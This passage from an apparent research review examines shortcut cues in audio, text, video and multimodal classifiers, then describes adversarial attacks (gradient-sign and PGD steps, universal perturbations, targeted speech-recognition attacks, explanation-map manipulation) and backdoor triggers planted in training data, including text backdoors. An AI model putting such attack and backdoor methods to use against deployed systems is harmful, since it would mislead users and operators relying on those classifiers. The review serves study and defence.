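An intervention of the second kind showed that some genre classifiers depended on sound that people cannot hear. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, studied classifiers with some of the highest reported accuracies on GTZAN. These classifiers use the scattering transform, which splits a recording into frequency bands and measures each band's strength and how it varies over time. The simplest version represents each moment of music as 85 numbers. The researchers examined the filters one at a time and found that 12 of the 85 numbers came from bands centred below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of human hearing.

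They then weakened everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels in the test recordings, checked that they could hear no difference, and tested the same classifiers again. The table gives average accuracy across the ten genres for four of the six feature sets. Guessing would give 10%. The last two columns are for classifiers trained and tested after removing 70 repeated or distorted clips, with no artist in both the training and test sets.

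| Features | Random split: original | Random split: filtered | Artists separated: original | Artists separated: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

With one layer of scattering, an inaudible change lowered the classifier's score by 47.6 points. To check that the band below 20 Hz contained information about the labels, the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of thresholds, on only the 12 numbers from that band. It reached 60.4% with the random split but only 22.5% with the artists separated. This suggests that the inaudible sound mostly identifies the artist or the recording, and genre only indirectly. Sturm and Flexer (2023)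 write in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* that this sound seems to have come from the way the data was collected.

Part of the loss may occur because the filter gives the classifier values absent from its training data. A cut of 30 decibels divides the strength of a band by about 32, and because the features are logarithms, each of the 12 numbers falls by about 3.5. With the artists separated, a classifier using only those 12 numbers scored only about 12 points above guessing, but filtering them lowered the full classifier's score by 32.5 points. Some of that difference might also arise because the 12 numbers are more useful in combination with the others.

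The classifier is a support vector machine, which compares each new input with stored training examples. In this version, an example at distance r has an influence proportional to

e^(−γr²),

where γ is a positive constant. If the filter moves an input far from every stored example, all these influences shrink towards zero and the decision depends only on fixed constants. The classifier then gives a default answer, whether or not the missing band was informative. Training a second classifier on filtered recordings would show how much accuracy the inaudible sound was really contributing.

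The 2019 study also gives a way to check whether two cues overlap, by comparing the sum of the drops in accuracy from controlling each cue alone with the drop from controlling both. For one layer of scattering, separating the artists lowered accuracy by 24.2 points and filtering lowered it by 47.6, a total of 71.8, while doing both lowered it by 56.8. The smaller joint drop suggests overlap, in line with the decision tree's results. But accuracy could fall only 69.2 points before reaching the level of guessing, so the joint drop could not have reached 71.8 even if the cues did not overlap. The classifiers for the two splits were also different, which is the problem the newer method was meant to avoid.

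This is one of the closest audio counterparts to the hospital tag on an X-ray. The researchers identified the cue, removed it without making a change listeners would notice, and measured a large drop in performance. However, the cue is a band of frequencies rather than a single frequency. A 30-second clip has about 600 Fourier coefficients below 20 Hz, and these could include several artefacts from different sources.

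### The length of a silence

In work by Müller and colleagues, a fake-speech detector did much worse once they trimmed the silence from the test recordings. They also trained classifiers on the suspected cue alone, a single number giving the length of the silence at the start. These classifiers had no access to the voice, yet they reached up to 85% accuracy and an equal error rate of 15.1%.

That result shows that the cue is in the dataset, and the trimming experiment shows that a detector depends on the silent sections. However, trimming only the test recordings also makes them unfamiliar to the detector, as filtering did for music. Müller and colleagues therefore both trained and tested other detectors on trimmed recordings. The equal error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Unfamiliar input cannot explain this increase, so the silent sections had been providing useful information.

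Trimming silence shortens it and also removes some of its faint background noise, so trimming alone cannot show whether a detector responds to the length or the noise. An experimenter could separate them by changing the length of the silence while keeping the same kind of noise, or by replacing the noise while keeping the length. There is strong evidence that detectors depend on silent sections, but weaker evidence that they depend on duration alone.

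The newer ASVspoof 5 only partly removes the cue, which remains in its training recordings. A detector can still learn the cue from those recordings, but relying on it should now reduce accuracy on the official test.

### Illness and recording conditions

Classifiers can also identify speakers with Alzheimer's disease from silence alone in the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100% accuracy for classifiers trained on only the silent segments. On other collections, and on Pitt recordings after preprocessing, the same methods were about 80% accurate, which is typical for the task.

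People with Alzheimer's disease may pause differently, so silence could contain some legitimate evidence. But accuracy from the silent parts was nearly perfect in this collection and not in others, which suggests that the two groups were recorded differently. The cue might be background noise, equipment or later processing. Like the decision tree for inaudible sound, the classifier trained only on silence shows that information was available. It does not prove that a classifier trained on whole recordings uses the same information.

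*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined claims that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech. The researchers collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.846 in an ordinary evaluation, but this fell to 0.619 after the researchers matched infected and uninfected people on symptoms and other recorded characteristics.

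An audio classifier can rely on a cough just as an image classifier can rely on a hospital's mark on an X-ray. If coughs are more common among infected participants, perhaps because many of them joined the study after seeking a test for their symptoms, a classifier that detects only coughing will do well overall. But it will do no better than guessing at telling infected from uninfected people when all of them have a cough.

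Matching changes which people are included and leaves the recordings unaltered, so it avoids the unfamiliar sounds that filtering or trimming creates. But it controls many characteristics at once, so the study did not isolate a single acoustic cue. The remaining AUC of 0.619 could reflect a faint sign of the infection itself or some characteristic the researchers did not record. Which explanation is right hardly matters for screening, because predictions from self-reported symptoms were more accurate than predictions from recordings.

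### Fake-speech detectors on newer recordings

A detector that fails on a new collection may have learned a shortcut, or it may only need a different threshold. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026) compared these possibilities for two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. AASIST has about 298,000 weights. SSL-AASIST has the same type of final stages but takes its input from a large speech network pretrained on other recordings.

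On ASVspoof 5, AASIST rejected 70.2% of genuine speech and SSL-AASIST rejected 57.6%. AASIST's average confidence in its wrong rejections was 93%, so low confidence would not have warned the user. The audit then tried two repairs: moving the threshold between "real" and "fake", and refitting the last layer. Each was fitted on one part of the new data and tested on another.

| Repair | AASIST error | SSL-AASIST error |
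|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| New threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Last layer refitted | 23.0% | 3.0% |

SSL-AASIST was still good at ranking genuine speech above fake speech, but nearly all its scores had shifted towards "fake". AASIST had lost much of its ability to tell the two apart. The detectors looked similarly unreliable from their rejections alone, but SSL-AASIST needed only a new decision threshold, while AASIST needed more thorough retraining. Some of SSL-AASIST's advantage may come from its pretraining data, which included the collection from which ASVspoof 5 takes its genuine speech.

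A missing cue could also leave the threshold in the wrong place. If a detector uses long silences as a sign of genuine speech, trimming the silences lowers the scores of genuine speech but hardly changes those of fakes. Genuine speech may still score higher than fakes because of other cues, but much of it now falls below the old threshold. This would fit the errors of SSL-AASIST, all of which were rejections of genuine speech. The audit did not vary the silence, so this explanation is only a suspicion, and differences in microphones, speakers or processing could have had the same effect.

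Lee directly tested whether AASIST relies on one range of frequencies. Part of the network represents the spectrum as 23 bands. Lee replaced the internal values for one band at a time with those from a recording of the opposite class and measured how much the detector's output changed. The most influential band had an effect of 0.038, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for replacing all the values at once. If the effects added up, 23 bands with about 0.03 each would account for the total. The evidence therefore seems to be spread across many bands, although a few bands might matter together in ways this test would miss.

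This is consistent with Kelly and Chockler's finding that altering one frequency can change a label, which is evidence that a classifier is sensitive to a single coordinate, not that it relies on it. The band experiment could not be run on SSL-AASIST because its internal values do not correspond to frequencies.

The audit is also relevant to how researchers identify shortcuts. Rubio and colleagues' definition of a shortcut requires the detector's internal representation to carry information about the cue. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the detector's internal values. One of Lee's probes used AASIST's internal values to distinguish real from fake speech with 98.8% accuracy. But moving those values in the direction that most affected the probe left AASIST's probability of "genuine" at 0.997, while moving them along the difference between the average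 real and the average fake recording reduced it to 0.033.

The probe's direction had no effect in two of six valid comparisons and a weaker effect than the difference of averages in the other four. A network can therefore contain information that a probe can easily detect without using it in the form the probe found. Lee's probes predicted the label rather than a cue such as silence, but the same caution applies. Even if a probe suggests a shortcut, an intervention is needed to show that the detector uses it.

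Only three of the audit's nine findings held cleanly for both detectors. Two detectors are too few to estimate how often a finding about one holds for another, but a conclusion about AASIST should be tested separately on any other fake-speech detector before it is applied there.

### Explanations that an attacker can change

Auditors often begin with a map of which parts of the input seem to have influenced the classifier's answer. Such a map revealed the source tag in the horse pictures. In audio, the map usually colours a spectrogram to show whether a detector seems to use a voice, a silence or a narrow band of frequencies. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, found that small changes to a recording can alter the map without changing the answer.

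One audit tested three detectors of synthetic songs on 100 recordings from the SONICS collection. One detector was a convolutional network, and the other two used attention, which lets a network combine information from distant parts of a recording. The audit made maps estimating which parts of the recordings affected the detectors' outputs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from the horse-picture audit, and Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients near the end of a network.

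Their attack adjusts the waveform to make the new map as different as possible from the original. It adds a penalty if the predicted label changes and another if the added sound rises above a masking threshold, the level below which louder sounds nearby should hide it. The researchers scored each altered recording as

(1 − (C + T)/2) × Q,

or zero if the label changed. C measures the overall similarity of the two maps, T is the overlap between their most important parts, and Q is an estimate of sound quality between 0 and 1. If C is 0.4, T is 0.2 and Q is 0.9, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

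AST's maps were the easiest to change and SpecTTTra's were the hardest. These were the two attention-based networks, so attention alone does not determine how fragile a map is. The attack could add more noise to dense rock and electronic music than to sparse classical or acoustic music, because loud, busy sounds can mask more of it. The masked attack scored high on automatic measures of quality, but these scores are estimates of what people would hear, not results from listeners.

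A map that changes under attack may still be correct, because the attack changes the input and the detector might reach the same label from different evidence. To distinguish a misleading map from a real change in the evidence, an experimenter would have to remove the highlighted sections from both the original and the attacked input and see how the detector's output changed. Adding random noise at the same level as the attack would be another useful control, since maps that change under ordinary noise would be unreliable even without an attacker.

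## Evidence from text, video and multimodal models

Classifiers for text and video also rely on cues, and one of the simplest ways to show this is to hide half of the input. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Nobody can judge this properly without the premise, so a classifier that does well on the hypothesis alone must be using some other cue.

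### Classifiers that never see the premise

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifiers did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, one of the largest datasets, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports 69.17% accuracy without the premise, about twice the accuracy of guessing randomly among three labels.

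The cue comes from how people wrote the sentences. For SNLI and the later MNLI dataset, paid workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so negative words became cues for the contradiction label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that the odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

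*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that classifiers could also predict the label from the hypothesis alone when language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. The models often added details about emotions or relationships, with words such as "enjoying" and "friends".

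These results do not show that a classifier given the full input relies on the cue, and neither do the results from fake-speech classifiers given only the length of a silence. Testing for reliance requires sentence pairs in which relying on the cue would give the wrong answer.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for a different cue, word overlap. A classifier could assume that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. This assumption correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

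In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions may not prevent a network from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and a network could handle those with a second shortcut that treats the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

The test, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. They cover the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, one for unbroken sequences of words and one for complete grammatical units. The rule gives the right answer for half the pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text. All four did well on MNLI's own test but labelled nearly every HANS pair "entailment". Where the rule was wrong, their accuracy was below 10%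 in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that exchanged subject and object.

Swapping "judge" and "lawyer" in a HANS example changes the correct answer but not the classifier's. This is almost the reverse of a one-pixel attack, so HANS provides evidence that the classifier relies on cues, not that it is sensitive to changes in a single coordinate.

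### How newer models do

Recently trained BERT models still fail the HANS test. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report an average accuracy over ten training runs of 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. The models labelled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment". Since that is the correct label for half the pairs, they must have been right on about 97% of those and only 7% of the others. Ravuru and Srivastava obtained 52.4% on HANS with BERT and 74.5% with RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining.

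GPT-4o, a much larger language model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without fine-tuning for the task. It may have done better than BERT on HANS partly because it is larger and partly because nobody had fine-tuned it on MNLI, where BERT learned the rule. A HANS score can also rise for the wrong reason. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "not entailment" more often, which is correct on HANS whenever the overlap is misleading.

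Later language models may still use cues in MNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrupted the text of several benchmarks and found that all the tested systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept far more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI, a dataset written to fool existing models. In the training data of one model, OLMo 3, the researchers found the premises of 72% of the entries in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI, and they rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset. This is some evidence against the explanation that the models had memorised MNLI, which is older and widely distributed.

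Memorisation therefore seems an unlikely explanation, and cues that survive the corruption are more plausible. However, ANLI is also harder, and harder questions may depend on more of the text. Word frequency may be one of the surviving cues, since *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models tend to rely on it when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

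### Editing a cue out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a classifier relied on individual cues by editing them out, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures. A language model proposed patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and a statistical test selected ten that predicted a label in MNLI. Another language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, it had been using the pattern.

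BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used a pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. The researchers checked 100 of the edits, and 94 had preserved the correct label. Many edits removed several patterns at once, so the effect measured for any one pattern is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

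RoBERTa's resistance to word overlap did not extend to other cues. On a collection of online comments, where a mention of a demographic group can act as a cue for toxicity, its accuracy on the worst-classified group was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised both to about 72%. The same refitting did not help on HANS, and Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that it cannot correct for grammatical patterns that affect all three labels.

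### Recognising the scene instead of the action

An action classifier names what the person in a short video is doing. In the training videos, many actions appear with a typical scene, such as skiing with snow. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes HAT, a set of tools that alters a video in three ways. It can remove the person and fill in the gap, replace everything except the person with a single colour, or put the person in front of the background from a different action.

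The third version is a video counterpart of Waterbirds. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used it to test Slow-Only, a standard video classifier that chooses among 400 actions. Slow-Only predicted the person's action in 11.7% of the altered videos and the background's action in 26.2%. The unfamiliar look of the cut-and-paste images could cause errors by itself, but errors spread evenly over the 400 actions would have matched the background's action in only about 0.25% of the videos.

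Zhou and colleagues also gave several models a choice of five actions, always including the person's and the background's.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion weights | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion weights | 45.7% | 48.4% |

CLIP and SigLIP2, which match pictures with text, received only the middle frame of each video, so they could not have used movement. InternVL3, a language model that accepts video, relied less on the background when it received more frames. A larger version gave more correct answers but hardly fewer answers based on the background.

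The size of the effect depended on the scene. When CLIP chose among all 400 actions, it gave the label "presenting weather forecast" to 89% of the videos with a weather-forecast background, whatever the person was doing. The background never led it to choose "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

In a smaller experiment with 50 actions, the researchers gave the Slow-Only network just the cut-out person. Accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. On videos with swapped backgrounds, it rose from 9.6% to 23.3%, and the share of answers that matched the background fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, about the level of chance. Accuracy was nearly the same on both sets, as expected when the network received no background. A swimming pool is reasonable evidence of swimming, so the loss on ordinary videos does not make the background a spurious cue.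 Cutting out the person may also have removed useful objects, such as a violin.

Adding training videos with people pasted onto unrelated scenes was a less drastic fix. It raised Slow-Only's accuracy on the swapped videos to 14.7% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones to 46.6%. For GPT-4o mini, changing only the wording of the prompt reduced the share of background answers by up to 9.85 percentage points.

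### When a whole modality is the shortcut

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as a picture and a written question about it. If the question alone usually predicts the answer in the training data, the model can reduce its loss without using the picture. Gradient starvation could then slow its learning from the picture. In this case the cue is one of the two inputs, rather than a property of an input such as a background or a silence, and the model largely ignores the other input.

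The amount that a model could achieve without the picture depends on the questions. If t is the text of a question and y an answer, the highest accuracy possible from the text is

Σₜ P(t) maxᵧ P(y | t),

which means always giving the most likely answer to each question. Suppose half of the questions ask about a disease that 90% of the patients concerned have, and the other half about one that 40% have. Answering "yes" to the former and "no" to the latter is right 75% of the time. A score of 75% without the picture would therefore reveal a weakness in the benchmark. It would not show that a model with access to the picture ignores it.

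Withholding a whole modality can be a cleaner test than masking pixels. A masked picture may still contain the same evidence in other pixels, and the choice of mask can reveal the network's answer. When a model receives only text, its correct answers must come from the question, general knowledge or luck. This advantage applies only to models designed to work without pictures, because removing the picture from a model designed to use one creates an unfamiliar input, just as masking does.

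### Chest X-ray questions without the X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. They collected 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. The table compares five multimodal models with two that receive only the question. Balanced accuracy is calculated on the questions that require the image. It is the average of a model's accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" and its accuracy on those with the answer "no".

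| Model | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Question and X-ray | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Question and X-ray | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Question and X-ray | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Question and X-ray | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Question and X-ray | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 53.0% |
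| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Always "no" | None | 52.0% | 50.0% |

MedGemma-27B-text, which was not given the X-ray, scored higher than two of the models that were, but only slightly higher than answering "no" every time. On one block of 452 questions it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B. That high score reflects a flaw in this part of the benchmark, because every finding in the block was present and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

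LLaVA-Med-7B received the X-rays but answered "yes" to every question. Its accuracy on the questions about findings was 59.7%, because "yes" was the more common correct answer there, but its balanced accuracy was only 50%.

To test whether models used the X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar input because the model still receives an ordinary X-ray. A model that read the images perfectly would change all its correct answers when the new patient had the opposite answer, and none when the new patient had the same answer. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% in the first case and 22% in the second, so it clearly used the image but kept nearly half of the answers it should have changed.

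Removing the image gave less consistent results. Without an X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64% of its correct answers. Given random noise instead, it and the other two multimodal models that used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. They therefore repeated only the correct answers that had been "no", or 25 to 41% of the total. Shown a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B mostly replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The number of correct answers a model repeats depends heavily on what it does when the image is missing, so it is a poor measure of how many answers depended on the X-ray.

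Even the models that used the image scored lower than specialists. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

A model can become more accurate without making better use of the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* compared differently trained versions of a model on four sets of medical questions. The most accurate version, at 58.8%, had the lowest scores for image sensitivity and visual reliance.

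### Covering part of an X-ray

Withholding the whole image cannot show which part of it a model uses. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tests this in models that write radiology reports. It takes chest X-rays with boxes marking the location of each disease and covers some of the boxes. A model has a direct shortcut if it still reports a disease after the visible evidence for it is covered. It has a contextual shortcut if covering other diseases makes it miss one that is still visible.

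Shortcut behaviour varied widely among the eight models tested, and the models that wrote the best reports were not always the best at basing them on the right region. A direct shortcut in this sense is not always a mistake, because a disease can leave signs outside its box. A model may also report a disease by default, without using the image, as the text-only model did. Comparing a model's reports on the covered X-ray and on one from a patient without the disease would help separate these explanations.

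### Silence at the start of fake videos

Detectors of fake videos can use both picture and sound, but a cue in the sound may be enough by itself. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found that fake videos in widely used datasets begin with a brief silence that real ones lack. This silence alone separated real from fake videos with an AUC of more than 98%. In the audio-only collection, by contrast, genuine speech had the longer silences.

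MDS, a detector designed to find mismatches between picture and sound, scored 99.2% when the fake videos began with silence and 54.9% once the researchers removed that silence. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the drop, because real videos also start without the silence and the detector had often processed such openings. It had apparently learned that a silent start meant a fake and had learned little about whether the sound matched the picture.

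*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, one of these datasets, the silence occurs in every type of fake that has artificial sound. A single speech-synthesis method produced all of that sound and may have introduced the silence. Detectors trained only on real videos were not affected, because they could not learn that silence goes with fakes.

These datasets still contain other cues after the silence is removed. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) found a strong association between the label and the combination of file size and video length in the 1M-Deepfakes dataset, and a similar one in FakeAVCeleb. A detector does not normally receive file size as an input, but compression affects both file size and the details of the picture and sound, so a detector could learn the same association from those details.

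## Attack methods that have been tried in several modalities

Image, audio, text and video classifiers can all rely on a misleading cue, but an attack designed for one modality may not work in the others, even if adapted. Some attacks alter a trained classifier's inputs, either with a different change for each input or with the same change for all of them. Others alter the training data.

### Small steps along the gradient

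An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate gradients as in training, but use them to adjust the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss L rises as each input number increases, and ε is the largest change allowed. The method uses only the sign of each entry, so practically every number moves up or down by exactly ε.

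These tiny changes add up because they all push the score the same way. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01 but with mixed signs. Moving every input number by 1 in its harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 31. Moving each number up or down by 1 at random typically shifts it by only √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.55, because most of the changes cancel. The harmful pattern is therefore about 55 times as effective as noise of the same size. In this model, that ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 126 for one second of audio (16,000 samples).

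Because real networks are not linear, the gradient changes as the input moves. Iterative versions, including projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient each time, and pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 1,000 photographs, allowing each colour value to change by up to 16 out of 255. One step fooled a ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the photographs, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

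The formula isn't specific to pictures. Dettmer and colleagues' filter attack on audio used the same kind of signed step to adjust the gains of frequency bands. Speech recognition is a harder target, because the output is a whole sentence rather than one label. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could still control it. As Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey, they refined a waveform step by step until the network transcribed it as a phrase of their choice. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, summarise attacks of this kind as a search for the perturbation δ that minimises

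‖δ‖² + ℓ(x + δ, t),

where t is the attacker's phrase and ℓ is the loss for that phrase. The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, and the second favours the chosen transcription.

Sound also needs a different limit on the size of the change. A hiss that disappears under loud music is obvious in a quiet recording, so one fixed ε does not suit both. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, instead limit the signal-to-noise ratio,

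SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²),

measured in decibels. They require at least 20, which means that the perturbation has at most 1% of the energy of the speech it covers. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, require 27 decibels, or about 0.2% of the energy, and turn this into a cap on each sample. If a recording's typical amplitude is 0.1, no sample may move by more than about 0.0045. In a recording ten times quieter, the cap is ten times lower.

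With these adjustments, gradient attacks work on speech recognisers. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that PGD raised the error rate of Whisper-small, a public speech recogniser, from 4.75% to 61%. A variant that carries over some momentum from earlier steps raised it to 78%.

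Xie and colleagues measured a much smaller effect on a version of Wav2Vec2 that transcribes speech. PGD raised the model's error rate from about 2% to between 11.6% and 17.0%, but it could change only three seconds of each recording, while the error rate covered the whole recording. White noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its loudness.

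Adversarial training, the standard defence, also worked on audio. After training by any of four such methods, Whisper-small's error rate under PGD was only 8 to 10%, but the strongest conventional waveform attack still produced rates of 30 to 39%.

An attacker could also treat a spectrogram as a picture and change its cells directly, but the result may not correspond to any sound. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network that identifies speakers, in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*. The full Fourier transform of N audio samples gives every strength twice, at frequencies k and N − k, and this network's spectrograms keep both copies. The copies must match in any real recording, but the fast gradient method and PGD changed them differently, and one line of code could detect the mismatch. Attackers can keep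 the copies equal, but this took a larger perturbation and more computation. Attacks on the waveform keep them equal automatically.

Attacks need more adaptation for text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Kapoor and colleagues describe HotFlip, which uses gradients to find the characters that matter most to a prediction and then changes them. TextFooler doesn't use gradients. It deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction changes, then replaces the important words with others of similar meaning. Both attacks still rank inputs by their effect, but they change a few completely, so they resemble sparse pixel attacks more than the fast gradient method, which changes every input slightly. Video needs less adaptation, and some video attacks save computation by altering only a few frames.

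### One perturbation for every input

To find a universal perturbation, an attacker looks for the one δ that gives the highest average loss over a collection of examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

within a limit on its size. The single Fourier attack on images is a universal perturbation that consists of one wave.

In speech, a universal perturbation has to work whatever the person is saying. Xie and colleagues computed one for Wav2Vec2 and tested it at twelve combinations of position and delay. It raised the word error rate from 2% to between 10.0% and 18.5%, averaging 13.3%. PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each recording, raised it to 13.5% on average.

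The universal perturbation and PGD gave surprisingly close results. PGD could have started from the universal perturbation and improved it for each recording, so its result is probably well below what a tailored attack could achieve. The comparison is good evidence that one perturbation can disrupt many recordings, but weak evidence that tailoring adds nothing.

A universal sound can do far more damage if it exploits how a particular system works. Liao and colleagues tested Muting Whisper, an attack that puts the same short sound before every recording to stop the system from transcribing it. The attack raised Whisper-small's error rate to 99.5%, but on versions with adversarial training the rate was only about 6%, hardly higher than without an attack. However, they computed the sound on the original network, and one computed for the defended versions might work better.

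For audio classifiers that output a single label, the closest example is Kelly and Chockler's mixture of "fake" signals, which worked on two of three fake-speech detectors.

In text, an attacker can add a fixed phrase to any sentence, much as the same faint stripes can be reused on different pictures. A reader can see the added phrase, though, while the stripes may go unnoticed. Kapoor and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with extending gradient attacks from characters and words to phrases.

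### Triggers planted during training

In a backdoor attack, a planted cue called a trigger makes the network give a label the attacker has chosen. Deng and Zhou (2024) found in *One Pixel is All I Need* that the trigger can be a single pixel. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet pictures, some of which had one altered pixel and a false label. Changing one pixel of a test picture then produced the chosen label 98.7% of the time when the altered pictures made up 10% of the training set, and 87.3% of the time when they made up 0.2%. The original network gave that label to 0.1% of the pictures, as expected with a thousand classes.

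Deng and Zhou also report success on every test picture, but in an easier test where an attacker with full access to the network could try many positions and colours for each picture.

The network had learned to respond to the contrast between the pixel and its surroundings. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every tile of the image, which is probably why a trigger learned in one tile also worked in others. In similar experiments with small squares, triggers moved to a new position worked better on transformers than on convolutional networks.

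The backdoored network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 81.2%, compared with 80.2% for the original network. For a smaller transformer, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.1%. The false labels are unlikely to have helped, so the improvement probably came from the extra round of training. Testing whether the backdoor reduces accuracy would require giving the original network the same extra training on unaltered pictures.

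The networks in this experiment learned to use a pixel at a particular position as a cue because doing so helped them fit their training data. The one-pixel attack instead exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves by accident. Most one-pixel research used convolutional networks, so this result adds to the evidence on transformers. It shows that a transformer can learn to depend on one pixel, but not how often changing one pixel would make an ordinary transformer fail.

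Backdoors are easy to adapt to other modalities because they need only a pattern that the network can learn. Kapoor and colleagues describe audio backdoors triggered by background noise or by a change in pitch or timbre. In text, the trigger can be a particular grammatical structure or an inserted sentence. A backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence had little effect on a classifier's accuracy on ordinary text. In video, the trigger can be motion blur or a lag.

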